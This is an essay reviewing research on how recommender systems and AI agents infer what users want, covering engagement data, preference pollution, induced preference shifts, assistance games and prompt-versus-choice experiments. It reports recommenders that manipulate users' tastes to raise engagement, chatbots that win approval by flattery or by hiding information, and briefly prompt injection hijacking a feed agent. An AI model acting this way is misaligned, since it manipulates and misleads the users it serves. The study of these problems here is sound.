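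This objection applies less to the studies above than to a general question about documentaries. Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets they had just read. When the researchers rebuilt each person's timeline from the answers, it was less angry but also contained fewer tweets from the other political side. People trying to appear open-minded would presumably have asked for more of those. The result also means that reflection doesn't always make people fairer, although in the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, users' considered answers were more even-handed about race and religion than the news feed was.

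Among students who used Instagram, 57% said that they would prefer a world without the app and 46% would pay for everyone on campus to quit for four weeks, as one would expect if some of their answers were aspirational. Among TikTok users, 33% said that they would prefer a world without the app, but 60% would pay for everyone to quit. The two questions don't measure quite the same thing, because a world without TikTok is a bigger change than four weeks without it on one campus. Still, if students had merely been claiming to be above TikTok, more of them would have said they preferred a world without it than would have paid.

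Neither engagement nor a person's reflective answer is automatically reliable evidence of what she wants. A reflective answer is stronger evidence when it concerns a specific item, when she has something to lose by giving it, and when she still agrees with it afterwards. Most services rarely collect answers like that, but they can collect engagement data without asking users anything.

### Khosrowi and Beck's challenge

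Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the people who build recommender systems lack a clear account of what they are trying to measure. Engineers commonly say that these systems estimate a user's preferences and use them to recommend good items. According to the two philosophers, this description implies a moral justification for recommenders, which is that they are good because they satisfy people's preferences, and that satisfying those preferences makes people's lives go better.

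Engagement can show that recommendations benefit users only if choices are evidence of preferences and satisfying those preferences is good for the user. Khosrowi and Beck contend that most research on recommender systems has no coherent theory of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies instead on old economic ideas that behavioural scientists and philosophers have spent decades undermining. They argue that the usual justification doesn't establish when recommendations benefit people, though they don't claim that recommendations never do.

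*Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) makes a more ambitious proposal than most, which is to replace systems that maximise clicks with systems that use prices to maximise welfare. It relies on an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, which holds that adding an option to a menu never changes the relative odds of choosing between the others. Suppose travellers split evenly between a train and a flight, and a second airline adds an identical flight at the same time and price. The axiom implies that a third of them will now take each option, so the train loses a third of its passengers to a flight that offers nothing new. The paper acknowledges that the axiom may not always hold. But a welfare calculation that depends on it will be wrong in cases like this one, even though it aims to maximise welfare rather than clicks.

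The best reply is that a service can be useful without a theory of welfare. A librarian who recommends novels has probably never defined a good life, and readers return because they liked the last one. Recommender systems could be judged by whether several imperfect measures of their usefulness agree. For navigation apps, the measures clearly do. Students use them, would need payment to give them up, value their existence, and say in only 5% of cases that they would prefer a world without them. Any plausible theory of welfare would probably also count these apps as useful.

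Designers can also state a standard in advance and test a system against it. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, elicited people's preferences before they made choices with the help of personalised recommendations. When the algorithm optimised only for the user's utility, people chose options with a higher expected value. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) uses a simulation of 250 travellers in a small grid city to compare a recommender that uses engagement signals with versions that add an explicit welfare test. Its benchmark is an "oracle" with access to every traveller's true preferences. The researchers could build it because they wrote those preferences themselves, which no platform can do for its users.

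This reply answers part of the challenge by showing that a recommender can have a clear standard. Kleinberg and colleagues' model has one too, since it separates what users do from what benefits them and specifies which self counts. But somebody has to choose the standard. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) considers letting users' combined preferences decide, using social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of adding up what people want. It concludes that this can't relieve designers of moral choices, because someone still has to decide what people will vote on.

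The practical reply also works best when different measures of what users want agree, which is when it is needed least. With navigation apps, people's use, payments and opinions all agree, so nobody has to decide which matters most. But the average TikTok user would need $55 to give it up and would pay $24 for everyone to lose it. To judge whether TikTok is good for that user, a designer has to decide which of those numbers measures her welfare, and that requires the theory Khosrowi and Beck find missing.

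## Preferences that change, and systems that change them

A correct description of what someone wants can go out of date, and the software that maintains it may be part of the reason. Suppose four people use the same music app and their logs look identical. None of them played jazz before March, and all have played it most evenings since.

Ruth has loved jazz for forty years, but she listened to it on vinyl until her record player broke. Colin found it dull until his daughter joined a jazz band. Mei had no opinion, but in March the app asked her to pick a favourite genre. She picked jazz because it was at the top of the list, and she has let the resulting playlist run ever since. Dan had no opinion either, but the app kept adding jazz to his morning mix and he grew fond of it.

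An agent that bought jazz festival tickets for all four would please Ruth and Colin, probably please Dan, and puzzle Mei. To tell them apart, it would need evidence that isn't in the log.

| Listener | Where the preference came from | What would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | It was always there | Evidence older than the log, such as her record collection |
| Colin | It changed | He used to skip the same tracks, and the change dates from an event outside the app |
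| Mei | She constructed it when the app asked | She gives a different answer when the app reorders the list |
| Dan | The app produced it | Similar users who, by random selection, got no jazz in their mix took it up less often |

Mei's case is not unusual. Brown cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them.

Dan's case is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe him without the app. Suppose an experiment finds that 30% of users with the jazz mix become regular jazz listeners, compared with 10% of users without it. If the mix discouraged nobody from listening to jazz, it accounts for two-thirds of the regular listeners in the first group, but the experiment can't show whether Dan is among that two-thirds. Waiting to see whether he keeps listening wouldn't help, because a taste the app produced can last as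 long as any other.

Chance can also look like change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, split a person's rating of a film into four parts:

rating = the film's general appeal + how generously this person rates + how well the film suits this person + the noise of the occasion

The noise includes the viewer's mood, the people she watches with and the difficulty of turning her experience into a star rating. If the first three parts add up to 4 and a bad day takes off 1, she gives the film 3 stars. A year later she watches it again in a good mood and gives it 4.5, although her taste hasn't changed.

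Some tastes clearly exist before anyone asks about them. Chen and colleagues used data from MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that researchers often study, where some members had rated a film years before telling the site they hadn't seen it. These members' guesses about how they would rate the film correlated with their old ratings at 0.67. They may have half remembered the films, but if they had made up their preferences on the spot, their guesses would hardly have been so close to their old ratings.

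### How the loop works

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes recommendation as a loop. The system shows a person the items it predicts they will like most. The person chooses one, tries it, and then rates it or plays it to the end. The system treats this response as the truth about the person's taste and learns from it to make the next recommendations.

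Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays half the tracks an app shows her in each genre. By chance, she plays the first jazz track and skips the first folk track, so 90 of the next 100 tracks the app shows her are jazz. She plays 45 jazz tracks and 5 folk tracks. If the app estimates her preferences by counting plays, it will put her preference for jazz over folk at nine to one and show her even less folk.

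Engineers can correct for this with inverse propensity scoring, which divides each count by the item's chance of being observed. Here that gives 45/0.9 = 50 for jazz and 5/0.1 = 50 for folk, which is correct. But if the app stops showing folk altogether, its count and its chance of being observed are both zero, so the method can't produce an estimate.

The correction also assumes that showing her jazz doesn't change how much she likes it. Suppose that after months of jazz she plays 60% of the jazz tracks she sees and still plays 50% of the folk tracks. The corrected scores are then 60 for jazz and 50 for folk. They describe her current taste accurately, but they don't show that the app helped produce it.

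### A star more, a third of a star higher

Many systems display a predicted rating next to each item, and this number affects how people rate the item after trying it. The same team had tested this in three laboratory experiments, published in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* Two of them used television programmes, which people rated immediately after watching.

In these and later experiments, the researchers showed people either invented predictions or real ones they had shifted up or down. Adomavicius and colleagues report that a one-star shift on a five-star scale moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. Showing an average of other users' ratings instead had about as strong an effect, and showing both numbers together did not increase it.

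People might rate carelessly when no money is at stake, so the team also let participants buy songs at a price they named themselves, up to 99 cents. Each extra star in the displayed rating raised the amount they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even though they had to sample the songs first. Politeness towards the system can't easily explain this.

Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars if she saw no prediction. The app predicts 4, so she gives it 3.35. The app records an error of 0.65 stars instead of 1 and appears more accurate than it is. If it predicts 3.35 for a similar programme, she gives that one about 3.12, and the next about 3.04. On these assumptions, the effect of a single bad prediction soon fades. It wouldn't fade if the app added a star to its predictions for every programme made by the app's owner, because each new rating would appear to confirm the inflated prediction.

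Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that a recommender's ratings influenced people's own ratings less when shown as graphics instead of numbers, but no design removed the effect. Lists of recommended items without ratings had no detectable effect on later ratings, though they still determine what people try.

These experiments mostly measured immediate effects, and little research has examined whether those effects last a day or a month. They are therefore good evidence about cases like Mei's, where the screen influences an answer as someone constructs it, but much weaker evidence about cases like Dan's.

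Evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a pre-registered experiment on MovieLens to measure how recommendations affect what people watch. Chen and colleagues report that in field experiments on the site, recommendations changed members' expectations of films they hadn't seen, which in turn changed what they watched. But someone who learns that a film is better than she thought has changed her belief about the film, and may still want the same things from films.

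### Estimating the change before it happens

A recommender that optimizes for clicks over months can get more of them by changing a user's tastes than by serving the ones she already has. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who hold them strongly tend to click more. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate such changes before releasing a new system.

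Their method starts with records of what an existing recommender showed people and what they chose. A model learns from these records how preferences tend to develop, then simulates what would happen if the same people used the new recommender. Preferences can't be observed directly, so the model relies on an assumed rule for how people choose, which raises the same difficulty as the example of the man and his gambling app.

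The designers also have to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compare the simulated preferences with those people started with and those they would develop if the recommendations were random, which the researchers call natural preferences. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see and understand everything available, but no such people exist. Random recommendations aren't neutral, since in the simulation they also moved people's tastes, though towards a different point.

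The table shows average totals for simulated users over a series of recommendations. The second and third columns of figures show scores for the items users chose, based on their initial preferences and their "natural" preferences, respectively.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
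| Aims for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Aims for long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have valued at slightly below zero. Adding the penalty kept it much closer to both reference points but lost about 30% of the engagement, which many companies would consider a lot. The paper adds up the three columns, giving the penalised system 16.05 and the unpenalised one 6.33, but this is unsurprising because the researchers trained the penalised system to maximise that sum.

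In a second, more informative test, the researchers trained recommenders entirely on the model's estimates and then scored them by the simulated users' true preferences. The penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the estimates were good enough to be useful. But the researchers had designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The test doesn't show how much real recommenders change people, which Carroll and colleagues said nobody had yet measured.

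### Alice, Bob and a reluctant poet

Even a perfect measure of a person's preferences would not settle whether to satisfy the old ones or the new ones when they change. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

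The assistant could follow her present preferences and order the food. This respects the person who is asking, but as a general rule it rewards software for changing people. In the paper's example, a man called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Judged by his preferences at the time, the first video scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the running total is −100 after one video, 0 after two and +100 after three. If showing him nothing scores 0, software that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will show him the videos when it plans more than two steps ahead.

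Following Alice's initial preferences avoids rewarding the software in this way, but she may have had good reasons to change her mind. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when he started using the software, it would act to keep him one, even if he later came to his senses. Following someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

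An assistant designed to satisfy Alice's later preferences, on the theory that people may judge best in hindsight, could succeed by soothing her worries about her health until she ate badly and felt fine about it. She would be sincerely satisfied with a result that would have horrified her earlier. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can get a good judgement by flattering the reader or hiding information.

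The remaining option is to use the preferences she would endorse on reflection. Somebody would then have to decide which of her possible selves has reflected properly, and she may never become that person. Also, however long Derek reflects beforehand, he might keep his ambition and it might still lead him to a life he hates.

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule, under which the software acts only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no software at all. In Bob's case this means never showing him the videos, which seems right. But the same numbers could apply to software that offers piano lessons to a boy who hates practising and would come to love it. The rule would then forbid something that many parents would call a good upbringing. Because the mathematics can be the same in both cases, someone has to distinguish the lessons from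 the conspiracy videos.

Help is still possible despite these problems. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Alice's assistant could remind her of what she asked for and why, and then check whether she still wants it. She would answer according to her present preferences, but she would at least have heard her earlier reasons.

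### Friends and cities recommend things too

Brown makes a broader argument about how recommendations affect authenticity, which for him has at least two parts. One is acting on desires one endorses on reflection, an idea he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The other is understanding oneself well enough to know what those desires are. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. She might realise this only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer.

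Brown thinks current recommenders do badly because they learn from behaviour that people may not endorse. But recommenders can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix offered her more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Polonski expected software to rely on old answers even when the questions were new, but these recommendations led House to reconsider her sexuality.

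Friends, books and cities shape people's tastes, as algorithms do. Someone who moves to Naples may become fussy about coffee, and nobody thinks her new taste is fake. Brown accepts that people become who they are partly through recommendations. An objection to recommender systems therefore has to identify something that makes their influence worse than that of friends, books or cities.

One candidate is that people can't find out why they received a recommendation. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London. A system fills her feed with content for conservative Muslim women because of her neighbourhood. Farah doesn't know this, so she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her family as a result. A friend who recommended the same content could have told her why, and she could have corrected him.

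Influence is also worse when it exploits weakness. Brown discusses critics of online manipulation who cite a leaked Facebook document claiming that the company could work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertiser could use this information to reach them at those moments.

The loop adds a third difference. A recommender can adjust to each person's reactions, while the cafés in Naples don't change overnight because a newcomer lingered outside one. If the recommender aims for long-term engagement, it can also gain from the change it causes. But the parents who wanted a lawyer in the family stood to gain too, and they never fully explained themselves. These features can therefore make human influence worse as well, and a recommender that explained its choices and had no stake in changing people might be a better influence than some relatives.

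Brown wants recommenders that people can control and that explain themselves. He admits that control has a drawback. If House had received only the music she asked for, she might never have seen the playlist that made her think.

### When the agent does the choosing

In the loop described so far, the person still picks from the list. When an agent picks instead, the log records the agent's choices. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) considers two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices the hotel is best for both. Even though both agents chose perfectly, the hotel company can't tell from the bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links.

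Gupta gives an example in which a planned change would make one kind of customer worse off by 0.3 units and another kind better off by 0.5. For both kinds, agents take one action 80% of the time and another 20%. The log then looks the same whatever the mix of customers, so the average effect of the change could be anything from −0.3 to +0.5, and recording more bookings would not narrow that range.

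Gupta tested the problem on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, giving both the same 2,400 invented tasks in travel, cloud computing and office software. Each task specified what the customer cared about. Mini made the best choice in 73% of the main test tasks and Nano in 56%. Gupta then examined whether the logs showed which of two product improvements the customers would value more. In all 36 comparisons, the logs were consistent with either answer. An artificial chooser that always picked the best option did no better, so the agents' mistakes were not the only obstacle.

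This result is weaker than it sounds because Gupta's method is deliberately conservative, and the experiment can't distinguish information missing from the logs from information that a larger sample would have revealed. In a follow-up, each model also reported which attribute mattered most to the customer. This settled three of nine comparisons, whereas the actions alone had settled none. A simple program settled seven of nine without a model by reading the customer's stated priorities directly from the input, which contained useful information that the log left out.

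The study had no human participants, and it is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gupta doesn't claim that delegation creates the problem, since two people who book the same hotel for themselves can leave the same ambiguity. The study shows that an agent can carry out its instructions well and still leave a record that is a poor guide to what its users would want next.

Gupta writes about what companies can learn about groups of customers, but a similar problem could arise for one person. Suppose the conference traveller's agent books her six cheap flights because it assumes she cares most about price. If it later learns from its own bookings, it will treat them as six more pieces of evidence for that assumption, even though it chose the flights itself. Her approvals would be some evidence, but she may have given them without looking at train options.

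Gupta suggests that agents keep a "decision receipt" that separates what the customer said, what the agent inferred, what it did, and what the customer later confirmed. The traveller's receipt might show that she asked to arrive by Friday, that the agent guessed she wanted the cheapest ticket, that it booked the flight, and that nobody has asked her how the journey was.

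## Asking people as well as watching them

An agent that can't tell why its principal booked six cheap flights could ask her. Early recommender systems relied mostly on ratings that users entered. Designers then turned to clicks and purchases, which are far more plentiful and predict behaviour well. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) objected that designers now tended to ignore what people said whenever it conflicted with what they did.

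Ekstrand and Willemsen cite Neil Hunt of Netflix, who said in a talk that the company couldn't distinguish value from addiction using its main measure, whether people watched films. They argue that when a viewer asks for documentaries but watches a sitcom every night, following her behaviour works only if she has misjudged what she wants. If she is unhappy with the habit, recommending more sitcoms will reinforce it.

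The two researchers suggest that users could help decide what a system is for, choose between ranking methods, mark friends whose posts they never want to miss, and say afterwards whether the recommendations were good. They accept that behavioural data usually produces better recommendations for films and shopping. The exceptions that interest them often involve goals people haven't reached yet. For example, one recommender ranks ways of saving energy by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests those within the user's ability. Someone who leaves the lights on every night may want this help, but their meter readings wouldn't show it.

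### No neutral way to ask

How a question is phrased affects the answer. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues point out in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) that people may choose differently when the same options are presented as losses instead of gains. A traveller might refuse to pay £20 extra to leave after nine, yet ignore a £20 discount for leaving before nine, even though the fares are the same in both cases.

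It also matters when people are asked, since someone like the man who gambled at night and looked for blocking software in the morning may give different answers at different times. A designer has to decide whether to use a person's latest answer, an average over the past week or year, or something else.

Most of the paper is an invented conversation among executives at a company that wants to give people the lives they really want. The executives propose several things the company could measure, and the table gives an objection to each.

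| What the company could try to improve | An objection |
|---|---|
| Use of the service, with occasional questions about whether people are doing what they most want to do | People often regret things they wanted at the time |
| How little people regret when they review what they did | They might have regretted the alternative more, or never known what they missed |
| What similar users with more experience valued and regretted | An unusual person may have no similar predecessors |
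| How closely people's lives follow expert advice or a philosophy they choose | Advice that suits most people may not suit this one |

All of these measures assume a view about what makes a life go well. But an answer can still be good evidence, and an agent can test it by asking again at another time of day or with the options in a different order. If the traveller still wants the early train, the way the agent asked probably didn't produce her answer. If she changes her mind, the agent has learned that she has no settled preference, which a single booking would not have shown.

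### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

People may also know what they want but describe it badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out. Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to test whether an agent does better with a person's written instructions or with examples of her choices.

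American adults recruited online first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how they liked to choose. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. For each person, the researchers set up two agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one given the person's first 13 choices and the other given the prompt. The agents' decisions could determine participants' bonuses, so people had a reason to write good prompts. The researchers excluded people who had pasted in text or written nothing informative, which left 267.

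The table shows how often each agent predicted what the person chose in the new pairs.

| Type of lottery pair | Agent given choices | Agent given the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (2 pairs) | 99% | 95% |
| Hard (5 pairs) | 69% | 66% |
| "Behavioural" (6 pairs) | 70% | 66% |
| All 13 pairs | 74% | 71% |

The overall difference is statistically reliable but small, about 0.4 of a question out of 13. An agent with no information about the person got 65% right. Compared with that agent, one given the prompt got about 0.8 more questions right on average, and one given the 13 choices got about 1.2 more. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, scored 75%.

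A few well-chosen examples were almost as useful as all 13. Two choices from the hard pairs, or two from the behavioural ones, did as well as the written prompt. Two from the easy pairs raised the score only to 68%, presumably because almost everyone answers easy questions the same way.

The behavioural pairs test for patterns associated with the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45. If both probabilities are cut to a quarter, she must choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. According to the standard theory of rational choice, she should still choose the $30, but many people switch to the $45. The more often participants departed from the theory in ways like this, the harder their choices were to predict. Each departure went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 for the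 agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people may have more complicated preferences, which they can act on more easily than describe.

The participants' writing seems to have been the main problem. An agent scored 73% when it used descriptions that Claude had written from each person's first 13 choices, so a text can contain nearly all the useful information in the choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. But Claude was summarising a record, so the result doesn't show that people could have described themselves equally well if they had written more. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the descriptions GPT wrote worked no better than the participants' own.

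The averages also hide large differences between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. A company that gave everyone the method that works best on average would give more than a quarter of its users the worse one. Letting users pick might not help much. Participants were asked which agent should decide for them, and 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

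An agent could use both what a person says and what she has chosen in the past, but the two sometimes conflict. When they did, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang think this fits known differences in how the two companies train their models. Whether an agent follows a person's words or her past choices may therefore depend on which company's model she uses, and she probably wouldn't know it.

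### Beyond lotteries

The participants' choices in the experiment were quite unlike ordinary digital traces, so the result does not establish that watching people generally works better than asking them. The researchers had picked each pair of options to be informative, showed people both options with figures such as the average payment, and attached real money to the result. A booking log contains whatever trips someone happened to take and often omits the options they turned down.

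In effect, both agents learned from a questionnaire, one with multiple-choice questions and the other with a single open-ended question. The result is good evidence for an agent that shows its principal a few well-chosen pairs of trips before booking anything, but much weaker evidence for one that infers her preferences from six flights.

The scoring also treats whatever people chose next as what they wanted. An agent would therefore score very well by predicting that the man with the gambling app would open it every night, even if he had asked the agent in writing to block it. This matters less for small lotteries, which probably don't tempt people into choices they regret. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that true preferences may be unclear when people give too much weight to the present or want to make a good impression.

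The new lotteries resembled the old ones, so the experiment barely tested one of the main advantages of prompts, which is that people can mention things no number of past choices would reveal. A woman booking a trip, for example, can write that she is having an operation in May and mustn't lift a suitcase for six weeks afterwards. But a trip has many more features than a lottery, so her travel preferences may be harder to put into words, and inferring them could take far more than two examples.

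### Some people give better instructions

Even when people want the same thing, some are much better than others at getting an agent to obtain it. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), where each participant wrote instructions for both a buying agent and a selling agent to haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere, and the buyer could get one elsewhere for $22,000. A sale at $20,500 therefore gained the seller $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Participants could rehearse as often as they liked and earned more when their agents did better.

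Results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who wrote their instructions. A numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63%. Using a better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent machine fluency and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. According to notes from a seminar on *Agentic Interactions*, weak prompts set strict limits such as a maximum price, while good ones describe the negotiating strategy and overall goals.

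People can also be wrong about which instructions will help them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on an international competition in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Many assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

Interviews might reduce these differences. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for the employees' agents, which then traded real belongings without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't get significantly better prices after the researchers accounted for those employees' higher asking prices.

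The model mattered more. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with only the stronger of two Claude models and twice with a mix of both. Among items that sold at least twice over the four runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. This seems to be the opposite of what Imas and colleagues found, possibly because nobody at Anthropic had to write a prompt, so skill at writing prompts had less effect. But Anthropic examined only one kind of instruction, with a small group of staff volunteers, so the question remains open.

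One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste very accurately, but he had no use for a second board. The agents couldn't check with anyone once trading began, so it had no way to find this out.

### Assistance games

An agent could treat what its principal wants as something it is still learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward. Researchers now call it an assistance game. The person knows what she wants, represented by θ (theta), but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. They observe each other's actions, and the robot updates its probabilities as they go.

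Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates goals from behaviour, assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. In an assistance game, both she and the robot gain if the robot understands her, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. For example, making a cup of coffee as quickly as possible is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would stop to show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

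In one of their examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so she prefers paperclips very slightly. Suppose also that the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| What she makes | Worth to her | What the robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
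|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.02 | 90 paperclips | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips. The robot can tell that she prefers paperclips but not that her preference is slight, so it makes 90 of them. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she values the two about equally. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 in value from her own work but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

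Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that users are likely to behave differently when they want to teach a machine. A traveller who knows that her agent learns from her bookings might pay extra for a train once to show that she prefers trains. If the agent treats that booking like one she made before she had an agent, it may overestimate how much she will usually pay.

The game assumes that she knows what she wants and that her wishes never change. The robot also needs an accurate idea of how her behaviour relates to those wishes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies. The 2016 paper showed that an assistance game is exponentially easier to solve than a general problem of cooperation between two players with private information, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that the full calculation is still too slow for a robot to do while it is helping someone.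 The 2026 paper offers an exact solution for a class of problems in which a single step can remove the robot's uncertainty.

### When a question is worth asking

Sometimes one question is enough. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that its principal wants the morning flight rather than the evening one, and the wrong ticket would cost her $200. If it books the morning flight without asking, the expected loss is 0.3 × $200 = $60. If a question costs her $5 in time and annoyance, and she gives a reliable answer, the agent should ask. If c is its confidence, a question is worth asking when

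(1 − c) × 200 > 5

This holds whenever c is below 0.975, so the agent should book without asking only if it is more than 97.5% sure.

The result changes if she might answer wrongly, perhaps because she misreads the dates. If her answers are right 90% of the time, acting on one still has an expected loss of $20, which brings the total expected cost of asking to $25. The agent should then ask only if its confidence is below 87.5%.

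For a small decision, the risk of a single mistake may not justify a question. If buying the wrong milk costs her $8, asking is worthwhile only when the agent is less than 37.5% sure. With two kinds of milk to choose from, it is always at least 50% sure of the more likely one, so it never asks. But if it orders milk every week for a year, a wrong guess could cost $416. Asking once is then worthwhile if the agent is less than about 98.8% sure, provided she doesn't change her mind during the year.

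All this depends on the agent estimating its own reliability accurately. If it estimates 98% when it is right only 70% of the time, it will book the flight without asking, and the expected loss will be $60. If it asks her to choose between two flights when she would rather take the sleeper train, her answer may not reveal that, so it should at least let her say she wants neither.

Questions can also reveal what the agent has assumed. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) is about robots that show people several ways of doing a task and ask which is best. If a robot carries the dishes at a different height each time but always stacks them, the person may guess that it is unsure about height and confident about stacking. Similarly, an agent that offers three flights at different times, all with the cheapest airline, tells its principal more than one that asks her to approve a single flight. She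 can see that it has assumed she cares most about price, and correct it.

### Ranking by answers and instructions

Social media platforms can't ask users about every post, but they can survey some users and train a model to predict how others would answer. Large platforms usually combine these predicted answers with predicted engagement to rank posts, according to *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025).

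On engagement alone, the friend's holiday photograph scored 0.55 and the insult aimed at a politician scored 1.05. A model might predict that a user has a 60% chance of calling the photograph worth her time and a 20% chance of saying the same about the insult. If the survey prediction has weight w, the scores become 0.55 + 0.6w and 1.05 + 0.2w, so the photograph ranks first if w is greater than 1.25. Designers still have to choose w. The platform also has to predict answers for anyone who hasn't filled in the survey, largely from their behaviour, so this method still relies on traces.

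Another option is to abandon predictive ranking and show posts from accounts people follow, newest first. Lazar and colleagues think this leaves users with too much work, because a feed becomes unmanageable as they follow more accounts. They would rather have a language model read the posts and compare them with a description of what the user wants. The software would need four parts:

1. A description of the user's preferences, in plain language, that she can inspect and correct
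2. A record of what her feed has already shown her
3. A way of finding posts and articles that might suit her
4. A model that uses the other three to rank the results

She could ask for less outrage and more local news, and the feed would change at once, without weeks of scrolling to train it. She could also ask why a post had appeared. Since the model can read the posts, it doesn't need to infer what they are about from millions of people's clicks. A small company, or eventually her own device, could therefore run the service. Lazar and colleagues hope it would serve people's considered preferences and not just their impulses.

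There is some evidence that written profiles can work. Lazar and colleagues cite a study by Ramos and colleagues in which such profiles performed about as well as a standard method that finds patterns in many users' ratings. But the proposal itself is untested, and Lazar and colleagues say that only building and evaluating complete systems can show whether it works.

Ellis and Huang's experiment suggests that a model should draft the profile from a few well-chosen examples and let the user edit it, although the experiment was about lotteries, which are very different from news. But few people use the controls that feeds already have, and Lazar and colleagues admit that there is no easy solution to this. If most users never edit the draft, the profile will still be an inference from their behaviour, although they could read it.

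A readable profile has other weaknesses. The model's explanation of a recommendation may not match what caused it, so correcting the profile line that seems responsible might not improve later recommendations. Web pages can also contain text designed to take control of a model, an attack known as prompt injection. Lazar and colleagues warned in 2025 that no language model was immune. A page's owner could use this attack to promote the page, and the hijacked agent would hold a detailed description of the user.

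### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that software serving one person in a particular role should aim to meet the standards appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet those of a good assistant. The person's preferences still matter, but satisfying them is no longer the whole aim.

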